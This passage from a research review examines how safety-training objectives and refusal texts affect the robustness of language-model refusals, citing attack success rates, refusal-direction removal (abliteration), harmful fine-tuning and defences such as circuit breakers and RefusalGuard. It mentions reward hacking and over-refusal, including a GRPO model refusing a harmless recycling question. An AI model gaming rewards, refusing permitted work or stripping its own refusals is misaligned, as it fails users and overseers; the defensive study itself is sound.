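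The theory can't explain differences between the methods either. The paper derives the same best model for BCO and KLDO, with the reference probability multiplied by *R*^(1/β). DPO also has this best model if the dataset pairs responses at random, because its loss is lowest when the margin equals ln *R* for the preferred response minus ln *R* for the rejected one. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a family of pairwise safety losses, which all share one best model. If such losses produce different hidden states, the cause must be how training approaches the best model and where it stops. It is reasonable to look there because the pushes fade so differently, but neither paper's theorems cover this.

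### Pairing refusals with answers on both kinds of request

The same theory also predicts that training on compliance–refusal data, in which the rejected response to a harmless request is a refusal, should teach a model to separate harmful from harmless requests better than training on ordinary preference data. An ordinary pair of helpful answers teaches the model which answer is better, but almost nothing about whether to refuse.

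An example using the theorem's classifier shows the size of the advantage. It assumes that a response is eight times as likely among answers as among refusals and that β = 1, and it ignores the normalising constants, as the proof does. With compliance–refusal data, the best model multiplies the response's probability by 8 if the prompt is harmless and by 1/8 if it is harmful, so the classifier gives a probability of 8/(8 + 1/8), or 0.98, that the prompt is harmless. With ordinary preference data, the factor for a harmless prompt is 1 instead of 8, and the probability is 1/(1 + 1/8), or 0.89.

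Haldar and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. They measured separation by the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far apart two clusters are relative to their spread. Unlike a raw distance, it does not change if every hidden state doubles in length. Two round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 apart have a Bhattacharyya distance of 4²/8, or 2.

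| Method | Separation, preference data | Separation, compliance–refusal data | ASR, preference data | ASR, compliance–refusal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.53 | 2.91 | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| KTO | 2.91 | 3.71 | 32.1% | 13.3% |
| BCO | 2.79 | 6.50 | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| KLDO | 2.53 | 5.75 | 22.1% | 10.8% |

Separation rose and ASR fell for every method, so the prediction held, although DPO improved least. The prompts were the same in both datasets, so this is a fairly clean test of the responses' effect. However, the experiment used one small model, and every refusal was the same sentence.

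The result supports preference optimisation over SFT less strongly than it may seem. SFT on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers already pushes harmful and harmless requests in opposite directions. Ordinary preference pairs lack this contrast between requests. Compliance–refusal data add it to preference optimisation, and DPO may then keep learning from it for longer than SFT would.

### Measured separation and attack success

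Haldar and colleagues also trained five models on 628 harmful and 628 harmless prompts with compliance–refusal responses. The table gives the separation after each method, with the ASR on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, in brackets.

| Model | Separation before | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.10 | 2.91 (6.2%) | 3.71 (13.3%) | 6.50 (4.7%) | 5.75 (10.8%) |
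| Llama 2 7B | 2.01 | 3.67 (21.2%) | 4.06 (3.3%) | 3.43 (0%) | 4.42 (8.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.14 | 1.20 (5.0%) | 1.76 (4.2%) | 2.91 (1.7%) | 10.13 (2.9%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 2.02 (87.7%) | 5.01 (40.4%) | 8.94 (3.1%) | 5.98 (1.9%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 (4.6%) | 4.25 (1.0%) | 11.77 (0.6%) | 9.19 (0.2%) |

Preference optimisation increased separation in 19 of the 20 runs. DPO produced the least separation in four of the five models, and slightly reduced it in Mistral. None of the runs used SFT on the same refusals, so the experiment can't show that preference optimisation separates better than SFT. The Llama 2 model had already had SFT on general conversations, and its starting separation was no higher than that of two of the base models. But because that SFT used different data, this is only weak evidence about the effect of SFT on refusals.

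The researchers took these measurements from the last layer, where the hidden states have to differ if the model begins its responses to harmful and harmless requests differently. Some of the measured separation therefore just reflects how the model responds. Separation in earlier layers, which Jain and colleagues did measure in their small models, would be better evidence of how the model recognises harm.

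Across the models, Haldar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between separation and the logarithm of the ASR (*p* = 0.027), so separation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. This evidence is probably weaker than the *p*-value suggests, because runs that start from the same model are not independent. The silhouette score, which measures how tightly points fit their own cluster, had a correlation of only −0.13, which could easily be chance.

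Individual runs often don't fit the pattern. In Llama 2, BCO produced the lowest separation and an ASR of zero, while KLDO produced the highest separation and an ASR of 8.1%. DPO barely changed the separation in Gemma but still reached an ASR of 5.0%. On ordinary preference data, the Llama 3.2 models trained with DPO and KLDO had the same separation, but the KLDO model's ASR was two and a half times as high.

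### On-policy training separated less

*f-GRPO & Beyond*, a follow-up by Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), suggests that RLHF separates harmful from harmless requests less well than DPO, even though the two belong to the same family of methods. The paper builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The new version, f-GRPO, treats above-average responses as aligned and below-average ones as unaligned, and estimates a divergence between them. The paper compares f-GRPO with an offline loss that estimates the same divergence from fixed compliance–refusal pairs, and with a hybrid that weights the two equally.

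These are the separations for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which started at 2.48:

| Divergence | Offline | Hybrid | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 8.29 | 10.52 | 4.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 9.14 | 12.13 | 4.47 |
| Pearson χ² | 17.33 | 12.48 | 6.31 |

The on-policy version separated harmful from harmless requests least for all six divergences tested, both in this model and in one with 1.5 billion parameters. Plain GRPO raised the separation to 4.62 in the larger model but lowered it from 1.16 to 0.66 in the smaller one. DPO was again among the weaker offline methods. It reached 5.77 in the larger model, and in the smaller one every version of f-GRPO separated the requests more than DPO.

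The offline methods learnt from pairs that marked the right response directly, while the on-policy methods relied on a reward model fitted to general data about helpfulness and harmlessness, so on-policy sampling may not be the only cause of the low separation. Haldar and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good. Their example is a GRPO model that refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. A model that refuses everything does not have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so low separation would be expected. Yet the smaller GRPO model had an ASR of 96.6% on SALAD, another set of harmful requests, so either it refused only some prompts or the scoring did not recognise its refusals.

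The follow-up's results also weaken the evidence for a link between separation and robustness. With the Pearson divergence, the on-policy model had a separation of 6.31 and an ASR of 1.5% on attacks optimised against it. BCO had a higher separation, 8.53, but also a higher ASR, 14.3%.

### Whether separation causes robustness

Separation and robustness could be correlated without either causing the other. A longer or stronger training run would increase both. A model that refuses more would also show both, because its final hidden states have to reflect its refusals.

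Jain and colleagues' experiment with scaling the weight change comes closest to a causal test, because it increases separation without further training. For SFT, separation and robustness rose together, as the view predicts. For DPO and unlearning, separation also kept growing as the scaling factor α went above 1, but they could not make these models more robust without losing performance on safe inputs. Scaling the weight change affects more than the distance between clusters, so even the SFT result does not show that separation caused the robustness gain.

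More separation could still help up to a point. SFT may stop before that point, and a method that keeps increasing separation for longer would then have an advantage. A model that already separates ordinary requests well would gain little from more. Results from the small artificial models are consistent with this. Testing whether it also holds for modern models requires comparisons that train copies of the same model with each method, and some of these find that DPO shifts hidden states less than SFT does.

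## The view that the refusal texts matter more than the objective

The refusals in training data are often short and almost identical, and this may make a model's refusals fragile more than the choice between SFT and preference optimisation does. A sentence such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" fits any harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it without learning why a particular request is harmful. The sentence is also unlike most of what the model would otherwise write. Later training on ordinary answers then has one narrow habit to overwrite, and weakening that habit weakens refusals of every kind. This can happen with both SFT and preference optimisation, because each trains the model towards whatever refusals the dataset contains.

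Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026). They call stock refusals "outlier modes", meaning responses that are improbable under the original model and hardly vary with the request.

### How uniform refusals are

Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the first five words of the responses. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses to harmless instructions, but more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

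Safety datasets are repetitive too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured the share of distinct word pairs in each dataset's responses. It was 20.5% for general instruction data and 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% for three safety datasets. The abstract gives only the 4.8% figure, from the most repetitive of the three.

### Refusals learnt like arbitrary sentences

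To see how models learn such texts, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions. They paired every harmful instruction with either a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural response written for that instruction, and measured how closely the model's output matched the intended text. With both fixed sentences, the match was almost perfect within about 100 steps, even on harmful instructions the model had not seen. The match stayed much lower with natural responses.

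The low score for natural responses means little, since no model could predict the exact wording of a response to a new instruction. The similarity in how the model learnt the refusal and the unrelated sentence is more informative, because the meaning of the refusal made no visible difference. But in both cases the model had to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones to produce the sentence at the right time.

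They also compared the size of the first training step for different texts. Using Llama-3-8B and the same four harmful prompts, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each gradient and the one for the fixed refusal.

| Training text | Gradient norm | Loss | Similarity to fixed refusal |
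|---|---|---|---|
| Natural responses, one per prompt | 7.34 | 1.23 | −0.05 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.22 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| Fixed text unrelated to refusing | 54.37 | 7.09 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal | 58.56 | 6.74 | 1.00 |

If the loss is averaged over tokens, as it usually is, raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The perplexity is about 850 for the fixed refusal and 3.4 for the natural responses, so the natural responses are much closer to what the model would already write, and learning them requires a smaller change to the model.

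Length could explain much of the difference in gradients, however. When token gradients are equal in size and point in unrelated directions, the size of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Suppose that the fixed refusal has 10 tokens and each natural response has 150. The four prompts share the fixed refusal, so its gradient averages about 10 different token gradients, while the natural responses supply 600. The average for the natural responses would be √60, or about 7.7, times smaller, which is close to the measured ratio of 8.0. This is only a rough estimate, because real token gradients differ in size and are not unrelated, but Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of length. A large first step also does not prove that later training will easily undo a refusal, which would have to be tested with further training.

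### Natural refusals with the SFT loss

Their method for producing better texts is called Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST). In the SFT version, an instruction-tuned model analyses how and why a request is harmful and writes a response based on that analysis, and a base model then trains on the responses. For Qwen and Llama, the researchers first had to weaken the writing model's tendency to refuse. This step cut the share of Llama's responses that opened with a conventional refusal from 94% to 0.2%, and raised the average length from 36 to 117 words.

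They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and then on 10,000 more harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful response, as judged by a language model. "Unedited" responses are those the instruction-tuned model gives by default. The last column gives the share of non-harmful responses that remained after the second stage. With stock refusals, for example, Qwen's non-harmful responses fell from 50.7% to 25.2%, so about half remained.

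| Base model | Refusal texts | Harmful before | Harmful after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| | Unedited | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% |
| | NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| | Unedited | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% |
| | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| | Unedited | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% |
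| | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

NEST produced the safest model in every case, both before and after the second stage. The loss was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the texts matter. But all the models ended up responding harmfully to more than half of the requests. In Qwen, the harmful rate rose slightly more with NEST (30 points) than with stock refusals (26 points), so NEST's final advantage there came from a safer start. NEST kept a larger share of non-harmful responses than stock refusals in all three models. Unedited responses kept as large a share as NEST in Mistral and a larger one in Qwen, which suggests that much of the gain in retention comes from avoiding a handful of fixed strings.

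NEST's advantage over stock refusals was clearer when the second stage consisted of school mathematics problems. That stage lowered Llama's refusal rate from 60.6% to 16.2% if the model had first been trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% if it had first been trained with NEST.

Longer refusals carry a risk, because explaining why something is dangerous can be informative. In Llama, before any further training, NEST gave the lowest overall rate of actionable harmful content, but at a stricter threshold for detail, the rate was higher with NEST (5.2%) than with stock refusals (4.0%).

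The refusal texts did not seem to change how well the model recognised harm. A linear classifier using hidden states separated harmful from harmless prompts with about 99.7% accuracy for the base model, the stock-refusal model and the NEST model. The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so the classifier may have relied on style or topic. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat easily separable prompts as a sign of safety.

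Zhang and colleagues propose perplexity under the original model as a quick way to compare refusal texts. They measured it on each trained model's responses to harmful prompts. Within each of the three set-ups, higher perplexity went with a larger loss of safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all runs, the correlation was only 0.28, so perplexity accounted for about 8% of the variation in safety loss. Reducing perplexity below 3 brought little further benefit.

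The measure also depends on the model used. Liu and colleagues found that refusals had lower perplexity than ordinary responses in models that had already had alignment training. Training turns a stock phrase from improbable to highly predictable, so low perplexity in a finished model does not show that its refusals are natural.

### Whether deeper supervision adds to retention

If shallow alignment makes refusals fragile, recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed should help refusals last. Zhang and colleagues tested a "deep" version of each refusal text, which trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, and a "delay" version, which puts a sentence of the model's own output before the refusal. They conclude that both reduce the loss of safety, particularly when combined with NEST.

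Their results give this little support. These are the harmful rates after the second stage for models trained with NEST:

| Base model | Basic | Delay | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 59.0% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.1% | 78.1% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.6% | 81.4% | 79.5% |

Neither variant made any of the three models safer in the end. The harmful rate often rose by fewer points, mainly because it started higher. In Llama, deep supervision began at 63.8%, against 35.1% for basic NEST, which left less room for it to rise. The deep version of NEST kept a smaller share of its initial non-harmful responses than basic NEST in all three models. With stock refusals, deep supervision kept a larger share than basic training in Qwen and Llama, but both models still ended slightly less safe. These were base models with only 1,000 safety examples, so the result does not contradict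 the benefit that Qi and colleagues found in a finished chat model. It suggests that training on harmful openings can be a poor use of a small safety dataset.

### Natural refusals with DPO

For DPO, NEST samples 50 responses to each prompt from the model being trained. One model scores each response for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, with negative harm scores for safe responses. The preferred response is the safe one with the most negative product of the two scores. A response with a helpfulness score of 2 and a harm score of −3 (product −6) is therefore preferred to a terse refusal with scores of 0.2 and −4 (product −0.8). The rejected response is the most harmful one, if any are harmful.

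The baseline used the safe and unsafe responses already in the dataset, which came from Alpaca-7B. After DPO, all the models went through further SFT on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Preference pairs | Harmful before further SFT | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Dataset | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| | NEST | 0.19% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| | NEST | 58.1% | 84.4% |
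| Vicuna-7B | Dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| | NEST | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The models trained with NEST ended up safer, but by only 2 to 4 points. In Alpaca and Vicuna, the gap between the two methods narrowed during further SFT, so NEST's texts improved the starting point without slowing the loss of safety. The baseline's preferred responses were not fixed strings, which may be one reason the differences are smaller than in the SFT experiment. With either set of pairs, Mistral went from almost no harmful responses after DPO to more than 70% after further SFT, so an excellent score after DPO is weak evidence that a model will stay safe.

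A second DPO experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the texts. It used one pool of responses sampled from Alpaca-7B and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred response among the safe ones.

| Preferred response | Harmful before further SFT | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| NEST rule | 13.3% | 60.8% |
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |

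Choosing the responses with the lowest perplexity gave the least safe model at first and the safest one at the end, as the theory predicts. The NEST rule, which does not use perplexity, did no better than a random choice. The effect is modest and comes from a single model. The starting rates are also far below the 58.1% that NEST gave for Alpaca in the main experiment, so the two set-ups must have differed in other ways.

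### Human-written and self-generated refusals

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar comparison in *Index SLM Technical Report*, made while training a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. They tried taking the preferred responses for DPO from a collection of refusals written by people, and from the SFT model itself with an instruction to refuse.

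The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model. Training on them made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities a model has already learnt. The self-generated refusals had neither side effect, so the team adopted them. Both sets were trained with the DPO loss, which supports the view that the texts matter, but the report gives no figures for the comparison. In its one example, the human-written refusal is a brief apology, while the self-generated one explains why computer viruses are harmful and suggests ways to protect a computer. The refusals differed in source, length and content at once, so their effects cannot be separated. The forgetting affected abilities other than refusing, so the comparison does not show which refusals would have lasted longer.

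Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which safety examples best preserve safety when developers mix them into ordinary fine-tuning data. With 50 examples of each kind, refusals of harmful requests helped more than safe responses that engaged with them. The number of examples mattered more than how they were chosen. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, their Llama 2 model scored 2.37 without safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones, and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly over categories of harm. With 1,000 examples, the model scored 0.57 with a random set and 0.53 with a selected one. Most responses in the dataset combine a refusal with an explanation, so these results are not evidence for short stock refusals.

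### Refusal templates and false refusals

The clearest evidence that templates have an effect of their own concerns over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each safety response into a stock refusal and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same requests with different combinations of the two. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

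| Safety responses in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% |
| Stock refusal and rationale | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals and rationale | 55% | 2% |

Removing the stock refusal from the training responses nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. A polite phrase with no safety content lowered that share almost as much as the refusal did, so a fixed opening seems to be harmful in itself. Varying the wording recovered about half of the loss. The model was slightly less safe without the stock refusal, complying with 6% of a second set of harmful requests after training on rationales alone, compared with 2% when the refusal was included.

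Kim and Kim suggest that a fixed opening encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. In one test, they added the stock refusal to a training response only when the request contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its answers to most other questions changed little.

Liu and colleagues also blame templates for false refusals, but their experiment tests this less directly. They trained one-billion-parameter models on data with different shares of safety examples. The false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety examples to 84% when they made up 40% of the data, and to 97% when they made up all of it. They also introduced FlowLens, which pools the hidden states from many layers and finds the directions in which they vary most. As the share of safety data grew, one of these directions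 turned further away from the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data. But the experiment varied the amount of safety data, not its repetitiveness, and more safety data meant fewer ordinary answers. Templates in the added safety data also can't explain the 63% false refusal rate without any.

### Varied refusals inside the model

Repetitive texts could also make refusals easier to suppress, because refusals with the same first token push many prompts' hidden states in the same direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds this pattern in a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where the changes caused by refusals' first tokens line up with the refusal direction. When the first tokens were more varied, the changes spread over more directions, and removing one direction tended to suppress refusals less. The paper concludes that variety alone is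 unlikely to be a complete defence.

Longer refusals had a larger effect in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates in ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points. Models fine-tuned on extended refusals still refused more than 90% of the time, although the removal damaged their general abilities more. Both studies concern changes to a model's activations, so they do not show that such refusals would survive further training.

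### Separating the texts from the objective

The choice of objective often determines which texts the model is trained on. SFT usually trains the model to imitate texts from other sources, while on-policy reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, which are natural to it. An apparent advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come from the texts rather than the objective.

Two studies of forgetting support that explanation. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on new tasks and measured the damage to other abilities, including safety. Reinforcement learning did much less damage than SFT, in most cases even without its KL penalty, and they attribute this to on-policy data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that in a toy image-classification task, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning if its labels were as close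 as possible to the model's original predictions. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Both studies concern the effect of new training on old abilities, so they bear mainly on the texts used to fine-tune a model after it has learned to refuse, and less on the refusal texts themselves.

The effect of the texts is difficult to separate from the effect of the objective. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on responses sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. SFT came close to reinforcement learning only when they collected new responses at the start of each pass through the data. The best texts therefore depended on the model's current state, and supplying them required part of the reinforcement learning procedure.

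The same texts can also have opposite effects under different losses. A model's own refusals make reasonable examples for SFT, but Razin and colleagues found that DPO on preference pairs made mostly of them caused the model to refuse less often. Texts from other models, which were presumably less natural for the model in training, did not cause this drop.

Zhang and colleagues changed the refusal texts under each loss, but their SFT and DPO experiments used different models and data, so the results can't show whether the texts or the loss matters more. Settling that would require training copies of one model on each set of refusals with each loss, then fine-tuning all of them on the same ordinary data.

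Changing the loss can also have a large effect without new texts. Liu and colleagues added a term to the SFT loss that acts on the hidden states in the middle layers, and their model then answered 86% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 51%. It is unclear why this worked, because the abstract describes a penalty on concentrating variance in a few directions, while the printed formula rewards that concentration.

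## The view that lasting refusals need a constraint on internal representations

Even with better refusal texts and a well-chosen loss, training acts on a model only through its outputs. Some researchers think refusals will last only if training also constrains the hidden states that produce them.

Proponents of this view start from shallow alignment, in which a model rarely starts a harmful answer but may still be able to compute one. They argue that if training disrupted the hidden states the model passes through when writing harmful text, the answer would fail however it began, and later training would have to rebuild the computation. A constraint on these states could also distinguish networks A and B in the earlier example, which refuse equally often but differ in retention.

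### Rerouting the hidden states of harmful text

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) gave this idea its best-known form in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method, representation rerouting, further trains a chat model on two datasets. One pairs requests with harmful answers. If the model already refuses well, the researchers delete the requests so that it processes the harmful text without refusing. The other dataset contains ordinary conversations, prompts from XSTest and, for Llama 3, refusals.

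A frozen copy of the original model supplies hidden states for comparison. Let *h* be a hidden state in the copy and *h*′ the corresponding one in the model being trained. At step *t* of a run of *T* steps, the loss is

α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) on harmful text + α(*t*/2*T*) × ‖*h* − *h*′‖ on harmless text.

The harmful-text term is the cosine similarity of the old and new states, so training turns the new state away from the old one until they are at right angles. The harmless-text term is the distance between the old and new states, and keeping it small helps preserve ordinary behaviour. The constant α sets the overall scale. At the start of training, all the weight is on the harmful-text term, and by the end the two terms have equal weight.

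Suppose the copy gives a harmful text the hidden state (3, 4) and a harmless text (2, 1). Halfway through training, the model gives them (5, 0) and (2, 1.5). The cosine similarity for the harmful text is 15/25, or 0.6, and the harmless state has moved by 0.5. With α = 1, the loss is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575. If training moves the harmful state to (4, −3), its dot product with (3, 4) is 12 − 12 = 0, so the harmful-text term falls to zero. Moving the state further, to (−3, −4), would leave that term at zero. The harmless-text term pulls (2, 1.5) back towards (2, 1).

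This loss explicitly constrains the geometry of the hidden states. Rotating all of them leaves the SFT and DPO losses unchanged but would raise this one, because the harmless states would no longer match the copy's. However, the loss does not specify what the model should write instead of a harmful answer, so the model can produce incoherent text rather than a refusal.

Zou and colleagues tested their method on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the response already had a harmful opening, Llama's ASR fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, which suggests that the method affects more than the first few tokens. Llama's score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

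Later work found the method somewhat weaker. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached an attack success rate of 100% after a few changes to one of the tests. That test is unrealistically strong because it alters the model's numerical inputs directly. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the released Llama model scored 0.76 higher than the original on MT-Bench, while a model retrained with the official recipe scored 0.18 lower, so the method probably reduces quality slightly. All these tests concern prompts and activations and do not measure retention.

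### Preserving refusal directions during fine-tuning

*RefusalGuard* applies a constraint to preserve refusals when someone adapts a finished model to a new task. The method freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit the hidden states at chosen layers. Before this training, the researchers find several directions associated with refusal in the original model. They call the combinations of these directions with non-negative coefficients a refusal cone, but the constraint is a penalty that covers the whole subspace the directions span.

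If δ is the edit to a hidden state and *P* is the projection onto the refusal subspace, the loss is

task loss + λ × average of ‖*P*δ‖².

The task loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the new data. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents refusal. An edit of (3, 4) then has a penalty of 9λ, while an edit of (0, 5), which is just as long, has none. The model can therefore learn the task without penalty through directions unrelated to refusal. Because the penalty squares the change in the refusal coordinate, it discourages strengthening refusal as much as weakening it.

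The average is over the new training data, which may contain no harmful requests, so protection on harmful requests depends on generalisation. Such generalisation is plausible because each module can move hidden states in only a few directions, which are the same for every prompt. If these directions all lie outside the refusal subspace, the module doesn't change any prompt's refusal component at that layer. The edit could still weaken refusals through its effect on later layers.

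The researchers tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. In the harshest test, they fine-tuned each model on ten harmful examples. They compared RefusalGuard with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, with circuit breakers, and with RepBend, which pushes the hidden states of safe and unsafe text apart. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench and DirectHarm4, two sets of harmful requests. "Most harmful" is the share of responses with a harmfulness rating at or near the maximum, and the last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

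| Method | ASR, AdvBench | Most harmful, AdvBench | ASR, DirectHarm4 | Most harmful, DirectHarm4 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 65.5% | 76.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 23.0% | 34.0% | 21.5% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 28.0% | 10.5% | 26.5% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 33.0% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard almost entirely prevented the loss of refusals as measured by ASR, and the other four models gave similar results. The harmfulness ratings are much less favourable. On DirectHarm4, a third of the RefusalGuard model's responses were rated among the most harmful, slightly more than with circuit breakers. ASR and the refusal rate add up to 100% for each method, so ASR seems to count every response that looks like a refusal as safe. Some responses may have opened with a refusal and then given harmful content. RefusalGuard clearly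 preserved the form of a refusal, but the evidence that it prevented harm better than the other constraints is mixed.

Benign fine-tuning is closer to what most developers do. After Llama was fine-tuned on the mathematics problems, its attack success rate (ASR) was between 34% and 39% with LoRA and between 3.5% and 5% with RefusalGuard, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. Training on medical questions and on general instructions gave similar results. But on AdvBench, RefusalGuard reduced the share of responses rated most harmful by less, from 42% to 24%.

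These comparisons change what is trained as well as adding the penalty, since LoRA trains weights and RefusalGuard trains edits to hidden states. The paper's best evidence that the constraint itself helps comes from a test that varied λ while keeping the same editing modules. Without the penalty, the ASR was 41%. It fell to 12% with λ = 0.1 and to 7% with λ = 0.5, the same as before fine-tuning, while the average task score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%.

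### Limiting which weights may change

A constraint can also apply to the weights. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual SFT or DPO loss but lets safety training change only a small "refusal circuit" with less than 1% of the model's parameters.

They look for the circuit before safety training by learning an on–off mask for every neuron in the MLPs. A mask scores higher if the model refuses with only the selected neurons on, if it gives harmful answers with only the other neurons on, and if few neurons are selected. Three models refused every harmful request in a separate test set with only the selected neurons on, and none with only the others on. The search used no harmless requests, so a circuit that refuses everything would also meet these criteria.

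During training, Yu and colleagues multiply each LoRA weight change by the mask, which sets changes outside the circuit to zero. They compare this with ordinary LoRA and with changes to an equally small random set of neurons. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest. Before safety training, the ASRs were 50.3% for Llama, 34.0% for Qwen and 39.6% for Mistral.

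| Model | Loss | ASR, LoRA | ASR, random neurons | ASR, circuit | Over-refusal, LoRA | Over-refusal, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 17.0% | 18.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| | DPO | 17.0% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 0.6% | 20.8% | 6.9% | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| | DPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SFT | 0.6% | 9.4% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
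| | DPO | 16.4% | 37.7% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 5.6% |

With SFT, the restriction reduced over-refusal in all three models but raised the ASR in Qwen and Mistral. With DPO, it reduced the ASR in Llama and Mistral but reduced over-refusal only in Qwen. SFT and DPO used different datasets, so the table can't show which loss works better with a restricted circuit.

Some of the lower over-refusal probably came from refusing less in general. XSTest also contains harmful prompts, and after DPO the restricted Qwen model complied with 36.0% of them, compared with 1.0% after ordinary LoRA. The choice of neurons seems to matter, because in four repeated training runs the circuit gave an average attack success rate 7 to 15 points lower than random neurons.

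Yu and colleagues measured these models straight after safety training, so their results provide little evidence about retention. The mask does not stop a later developer from changing the same neurons. Yu and colleagues also found that separate searches in one model produced different circuits, which overlapped by only 26% on average. Protecting one circuit could therefore leave others exposed, though several working circuits might provide some redundancy if further training does not damage them all.

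### Constraints under continued training

A constraint in the loss, like the KL penalty in RLHF, acts only during training that includes it. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about fifteen methods for protecting open models against harmful fine-tuning. Each prepares the model for a limited range of later training, such as weight changes up to a certain size or a short simulated attack, but nothing keeps the model within that range after its release.

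They tested six of the methods on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by continuing harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. All 72 protected runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, and the average StrongREJECT score rose by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the protected versions of Llama 3.1 finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. However, one method kept harmfulness low throughout on the Zephyr model, and in some runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability.

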